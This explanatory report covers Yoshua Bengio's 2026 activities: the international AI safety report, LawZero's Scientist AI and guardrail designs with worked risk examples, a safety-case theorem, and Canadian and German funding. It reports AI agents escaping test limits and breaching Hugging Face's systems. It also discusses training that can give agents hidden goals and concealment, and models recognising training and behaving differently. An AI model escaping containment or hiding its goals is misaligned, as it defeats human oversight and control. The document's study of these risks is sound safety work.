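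The United States did not back the 2026 edition, as Bengio confirmed when it appeared. Its nominee to the panel in 2024 was Saif M. Khan of the Commerce Department, but the 2026 list has no American nominee. American academics still helped write the text and American companies reviewed it, so the scientific loss was probably modest. The political loss is larger because the government with the most power over the leading developers has no stake in the findings.

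Policy specialists had that absence in mind when they met at the British High Commission in Ottawa in June 2026 to discuss the report. BetaKit's *AI experts want a middle-power coalition to set safety guardrails* describes speakers who wanted countries such as Canada to set rules together, apart from Washington and Beijing. Bengio told the meeting by video that Canada had a lot to gain from AI and a lot to lose. One adviser said that if Prime Minister Mark Carney called for a pause in AI development, "nothing would happen", because Canada lacks the necessary chips.

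### What the events of 2026 overtook

The second report used evidence published before December 2025, and parts of it were soon out of date, including its half-hour figure for coding tasks and its judgement that long autonomous operation was "not yet feasible". By late 2026, agents often finished software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more.

In July 2026 several OpenAI agents escaped the limits of a test and breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A parliamentary committee raised the incident with the British AI minister in the House of Commons' *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026). The February report had listed three conditions for loss of control: sufficient ability, a tendency to use it harmfully and an environment that allows it. In the United Nations' *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), Bengio said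 that all three had come together "in a real system, not a laboratory". The February finding that such behaviour appeared mainly in laboratories no longer holds.

The incident may also refute the claim that current systems cannot cause loss of control, depending partly on how the term is defined. In February it meant that regaining control would be extremely costly or impossible. The UN panel's brief on the incident uses it for any situation in which people cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous system. People did stop these agents, so the incident does not meet the older definition, but it comes much closer to the newer one. The panel did not predict a severe loss of control, and the immediate lesson it drew was that basic cybersecurity practices had been neglected. Its more serious concern was that current training can lead agents to adopt goals of their own and hide what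 they do.

A third edition is unconfirmed. In 2025 Britain agreed to keep the secretariat until the report had a long-term international home, and in March 2026 a government minister still described the UK as the secretariat in a written answer, *Artificial Intelligence* (Lloyd, 2026). Mila's contract expired at the end of that month. Bengio's next large assessment may instead come from the UN panel, whose first comprehensive report is due in 2027 (United Nations, 2026).

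## LawZero, Scientist AI and the governments that fund it, 2025 to 2026

As chair of the safety report, Bengio could only review other people's safeguards. Since June 2025 he has also been trying to build one at LawZero, a non-profit laboratory in Montreal. Its main project is Scientist AI, a design that is the reason for his new optimism, though the case for it is so far mostly mathematical. Private donors funded the laboratory's start, and Canada and Germany have since promised much more money.

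### The laboratory

LawZero grew out of Mila, which hosted the project before its launch and became its operating partner. It has been a separate corporation since May 2025. At its launch on 3 June, LawZero had more than 15 researchers and said it had chosen the non-profit form to be "insulated from market and government pressures" (LawZero, 2025). Bengio was president and scientific director. Sam Ramadori, the head of BrainBox AI, joined as co-president and executive director. By July 2026, Bengio was co-president and scientific director.

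In *Introducing LawZero*, Bengio questioned whether AI should keep imitating human intelligence, including the ability to pursue goals, as his own research had long done.

### Understanding without goals

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) set out the design for Scientist AI in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, four months before the launch. They argue that an AI can escape human control only if it has intelligence, ways of acting on the world, and goals, meaning a preference for some outcomes over others. Scientist AI would have intelligence but no goals, and its only action would be to answer questions with probabilities.

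The design has two parts. One is a world model, which generates theories that could explain the data, written as statements about causes and effects. Each theory gets a weight that depends on how well it fits the data and how short it is. Usually, each extra bit of length halves the weight, so if two theories fit equally well and one is ten bits longer, the longer one gets about a thousandth of the other's weight.

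The second part, the inference machine, takes a question and a possible answer and returns the probability that the answer is true, averaged over the weighted theories. This probability usually cannot be calculated exactly, so a neural network would learn to approximate it. For example, estimating how likely grass is to be wet if it has rained is easy, but working back from wet grass to rain requires considering snow, sprinklers and every other possible cause.

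The network could practise on examples that the world model generates, which should reduce the need for real data. Bengio and colleagues compare this to Go, whose rules fit on a page, though playing well takes a large network. The GFlowNet, which Bengio's group developed before he turned to safety, is one candidate for the training method. Researchers had used such methods only on short theories in narrow fields and did not yet know whether they would work at the scale of the leading AI models.

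Neither part is supposed to have goals. The data and the starting weights fix a single correct probability for each question, which leaves no freedom to pick an answer for its effect on the world. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* contrasts this with today's assistants, which developers train to please. Scientist AI would also keep no memory between questions. More computing power should bring its answers closer to the correct ones. Bengio and colleagues cite evidence that current models, by contrast, become more prone to deception as developers scale them up.

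A forecast can change the outcome it predicts, as when a published election forecast affects the vote. The proposed remedy is to ask the AI how probable the outcome would be in an imagined world where the AI does not exist or has no influence.

A more serious objection is that anyone could turn the predictor into an agent. A user could ask what an agent would do to reach some goal, carry out the answer, report the result and ask again. Bengio and colleagues concede this. They propose using a second copy of Scientist AI to screen questions and answers for danger, and say that laws and treaties would also be necessary. *A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, points out that the guarantee no longer holds once someone adds software that turns the predictor into an agent, and calls keeping such software out "a governance commitment".

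LawZero now wants to build such an agent itself. In an interview recorded in April 2026, Bengio told the careers organisation 80,000 Hours that the same kind of mathematics could produce an agent with similar guarantees. This would address the objection that a system that only answers questions could never compete commercially. It also gives up some of the simplicity of the original proposal, whose main attraction was that there would be no agent to control.

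### The guardrail

LawZero's nearest practical aim is a guardrail, which estimates the harm another AI's proposed action could do and blocks the action if the estimate is too high. Suppose, to take an invented example, that an AI agent asks to delete what look like duplicate patient records at a hospital. The hospital's limit is a 0.01 probability of serious harm. The guardrail has three theories about the records:

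| Theory | Probability of the theory | Probability of harm if it is true | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| The records are exact duplicates | 0.70 | 0.001 | 0.0007 |
| A few contain notes found nowhere else | 0.25 | 0.02 | 0.0050 |
| Another program uses them to set drug doses | 0.05 | 0.60 | 0.0300 |

A guardrail that used only the most likely theory would put the risk at 0.001 and allow the deletion. Adding the products gives an average risk of about 0.036, most of which comes from a theory that is probably false. This average is over the limit, so a guardrail that used it would block the deletion.

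The average can also underestimate the real risk, which is 0.60 if the third theory is true. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) looked for an estimate that the real risk would be unlikely to exceed. They assume that one of the theories is right, without knowing which. The safe course is to use the highest risk estimate from any of the theories, after excluding those that are too implausible.

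Their simpler rule picks the theory with the largest product and uses its harm estimate, here 0.60. They prove that with enough data the real risk will be no higher than this estimate, but they do not establish how much data is enough. The proof also assumes that observations are independent and come from the same unchanging source, which is rarely true for an agent whose actions affect what it sees next.

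A second rule drops that assumption. It ranks the theories by probability and keeps each one whose probability is at least a fraction α of the combined probability of that theory and all the likelier ones. It then uses the worst harm estimate among the theories it has kept. In the hospital example:

- With α at 0.3, only the first theory remains, and the rule allows the deletion at 0.001.
- With α at 0.1, the second theory also remains, and the rule blocks the deletion at 0.02.
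- With α at 0.04, all three remain, and the estimate is 0.60.

For the estimate to hold at all times with 95% probability, α must be less than 0.05 times the probability the system assigned to the true theory before it saw any data. If that probability was 0.1, α must be below 0.005. Both rules apply only if the true theory is among those the system considers. For a real hospital, nobody knows the true theory's starting probability, so the choice of α would be partly a guess.

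Bengio and colleagues tested these rules in a simple simulated game. An agent chose among ten actions up to 25 times, learning about their rewards as it went, and any reward above a set level caused an explosion that ended the game. The hidden reward formula had 1,024 possible versions. Over 10,000 games, the second rule with a low α prevented most explosions by rejecting almost every action, so the agent earned little. Averaging prevented all explosions when the limit was strict but allowed many when it was loose.

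Even a guardrail that knew the true reward rule often failed when it allowed up to a 10% risk per action. Over 25 actions that each carry a 10% risk, the chance of at least one explosion is about 93%. A real guardrail would have to track how small risks add up, which is harder than judging one action at a time. The game shows how caution trades off against usefulness, but it is far too simple to show whether a neural network could estimate such risks in a hospital.

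Cost is another difficulty. In the 2025 paper, Bengio and colleagues say a guardrail must be at least as capable as the AI it checks, or the AI may find ways around it. LawZero would then have to keep up with companies that spend far more. Wiblin, who conducted the April interview, summarised the critics' view that Scientist AI may come too late to matter because frontier AI advances so fast and costs so much to match.

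LawZero plans to adapt an existing frontier model into a guardrail in the short term and to train Scientist AI from scratch in the longer term. This is sensible, but the guardrail, which is likely to be ready first, would offer weaker assurances because it would start from a model trained in the ways Bengio considers dangerous.

No company has to use the result, either. Bengio and colleagues hope that a safe way to get AI's benefits would make it easier for governments to agree on rules. Companies would probably accept a guardrail more readily than a replacement for agents, since they could add one and keep their own products. But the guardrail would slow the agent down and sometimes block useful actions, and a competitor could leave it out.

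### The 2026 safety case

In July 2026 LawZero published *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026), a formal argument that training would be unlikely to give Scientist AI hidden goals. The argument starts with the training data. Software would label almost all text as a record that somebody made a claim, with the source and date. Only measurements, completed computations and proofs would count as facts. If the Flat Earth Society wrote that the Earth is accelerating upwards, the system would learn that the society wrote this and would have to judge separately whether it is true. Users could then ask the system what is true, whereas a chatbot tends to answer with what a person would say.

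There is no finished method for this labelling, only a list of requirements. Verified facts are rare outside science, so the system might also handle factual questions on other subjects badly. Bengio and colleagues reply that training would make the system consider the truth of each claim in the data as one possible explanation for why someone made it, which would give the system practice on every subject. They admit that whether this works is an empirical question.

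Training would also use a fixed set of data and never reward the system for what happened after people used its answers. LawZero calls this consequence invariance. It is meant to address the worry that a system trained for accuracy might learn to make the world easier to predict. Under this kind of training, changing the world would not improve the system's score. Later events could enter the data for a future version, but only as ordinary observations.

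Goals might still arise by accident. The central theorem puts a limit on the probability that training produces a dangerous predictor, meaning one that raises the odds of some chosen harm by more than an agreed amount even with its guardrail on:

probability of a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R

Before training, a network's connections are random. R is the largest share of dangerous predictors found among such random networks with about the same training error. C is the most that training can multiply this share. In a hypothetical case where R is one in a million and C is 100, the probability that training produces a dangerous predictor is at most one in 10,000. Bengio and colleagues say that neither quantity can be calculated directly in practice. The proof takes only a few lines, assuming C exists. The theorem is reassuring only if both numbers are small, which they argue for but have not proved.

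They expect R to be tiny because serious harm would take many errors in the same direction. Their example is a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot that harms 100 users over 100 critical exchanges each. If one predictor in 100 made any given error, and the errors were independent, the share of predictors making all 10,000 errors would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. They call the figure illustrative, and the theorem does not assume independence.

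The example's weak point is its assumption that errors are independent, because errors in neural networks often share a cause. A predictor that generally underestimated the harm of flattery could make thousands of those errors at once, without any plan. R might still be small, but the huge exponent is little evidence of that.

In his talk *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, Bengio gave the same reason for doubting that goals would re-emerge: predictors with goals make up an exponentially small part of all possible predictors. Training does not pick predictors at random, though, so their rarity helps only if C is small too. Bengio and colleagues argue that C should be small because nothing in the training rewards harm. This is plausible for harm unrelated to accuracy, but it is harder to be confident about planning or strategic reasoning, which might improve predictions.

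A network might also contain information that its answers do not reveal. LawZero would have the system write out the statements behind an answer and give each a probability. A misleading explanation would then usually produce inconsistencies, which training would penalise. Bengio and colleagues accept that this check could miss knowledge the system cannot put into words.

LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) states that its argument does not cover deliberate misuse, isolated honest mistakes or larger agents built on the predictor. The argument therefore does not cover the agent Bengio described in April.

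LawZero proposed experiments to test the safety case but reported no results from them. One is to train many predictors from different random starting points and search for dangerous ones among those with similar errors. Finding many dangerous predictors would refute the claim that R is small, though a failure to find any would not prove it. Another is to retrain an existing language model with the new method and see whether it becomes safer and more accurate.

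In one of LawZero's experiments on ordinary language models, listed in its *Research*, the team disturbed a model's internal activity while it processed one sentence, either by switching off some units or by adding random noise. They then asked the model which sentence they had disturbed. Models with 8 to 32 billion parameters could easily identify the sentence, often with perfect accuracy, and could learn from examples to distinguish the two kinds of disturbance. Developers sometimes switch off units during training, so a model might be able to recognise that it is in training and behave differently. The result supports Bengio's concerns about current AI but does not test Scientist AI, his proposed alternative.

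### Who has paid for it

LawZero started with about US$30 million from private donors, including the Future of Life Institute, the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, Open Philanthropy, Schmidt Sciences and the Silicon Valley Community Foundation. In August 2025 the Gates Foundation added a grant for new benchmarks and algorithms. The amount is undisclosed, but Hemmadi (2025) reported in *Gates Foundation backs Bengio’s LawZero for AI safety research* that LawZero's total funding had passed US$35 million, so the grant was probably no more than about US$5 million.

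Canadian public money first appears in a much smaller grant. On 4 June 2025, the day after the launch, CIFAR announced ten projects under the research programme it runs for CAISI, the safety institute within the federal innovation department. Each project received C$100,000 for one year and could support up to two postdoctoral researchers, according to *CIFAR announces first AI safety Catalyst Grants under new national program* (Brooks, 2025).

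Bengio's project uses GFlowNets to train AI to explain what people say by inferring their hidden reasons for saying it. The eventual aim is a guardrail for AI agents. CIFAR lists him as a Mila researcher for the project and does not mention LawZero, but the research is close to LawZero's. The other projects ranged from foreign disinformation to automated chemistry laboratories, so CAISI was not singling out his approach.

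In July 2025 Bengio also joined the advisory board of a British-led, CAISI-supported research project on keeping AI under human oversight. The Government of Canada (2025) said researchers could apply for up to $1.8 million and computing time. There is no sign that LawZero received any of the money.

Ottawa moved towards supporting LawZero directly in February 2026. On 14 February Canada and Germany signed an AI declaration that named LawZero's work as a possible area of cooperation, according to the Government of Canada's *Canada and Germany sign AI joint declaration and launch Sovereign Technology Alliance* (2026). Five days later Evan Solomon, the federal AI minister, said Ottawa had signed a letter of intent to be a "meaningful backer". Hemmadi (2026), in *Ottawa will back LawZero as Bengio’s research lab seeks money to expand*, reported that LawZero was then starting a campaign to expand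 to more than 200 staff but could not yet say how much money it wanted. The Gentle Light's *Ottawa plans major investment in LawZero to support AI safety* cites an unnamed source who put the amount under discussion at more than $100 million.

On 16 September 2026, at the ALL IN conference in Montreal, Canada and Germany announced funding of up to C$300 million for LawZero. BetaKit's *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany* (2026) reported that LawZero had "secured" the full amount, but LawZero's own headline (2026) was "a commitment of up to $300M", so the figure is a maximum. Each country's share, the conditions and the amount paid so far appear to be unpublished.

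LawZero plans to hire more researchers, open an office in Berlin and set up its own computing capacity in Canada with the data-centre companies Hypertec and 5C. The computing capacity matters because testing whether Scientist AI works at scale requires training a large version.

### Sovereignty, trust and independence

Solomon said the September funding would strengthen "Canada's sovereign AI capacity" and ensure that the next generation of AI was built "on Canadian terms". The February declaration aimed to commercialise research and reduce dependence on foreign technology. Solomon has also presented the support for LawZero as part of building trust in AI. He has a practical reason to want that trust because, according to BetaKit's *Canada’s AI safety institute pledges $1 million to UK counterpart*, he was aggressively encouraging Canadian companies to adopt AI.

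LawZero says AI should be a global public good. That fits Ottawa's aims as long as LawZero can share its methods abroad. The aims would conflict if a government wanted to keep a valuable method within its borders, or wanted a product before the safety case was ready.

The claim that LawZero is insulated from government pressure is harder to accept now than at the launch. As a non-profit, LawZero has no shareholders, but a government can still delay a payment or decline to renew its support. Even after currency conversion, C$300 million is several times what LawZero had reported raising from donors by August 2025, so if the governments pay most of it, they will probably be its largest funders by far. Having two government funders may help, since neither could easily redirect the work alone. The best protection would be a funding agreement that, for example, specifies who can stop the payments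 and guarantees that LawZero may publish results its funders dislike.
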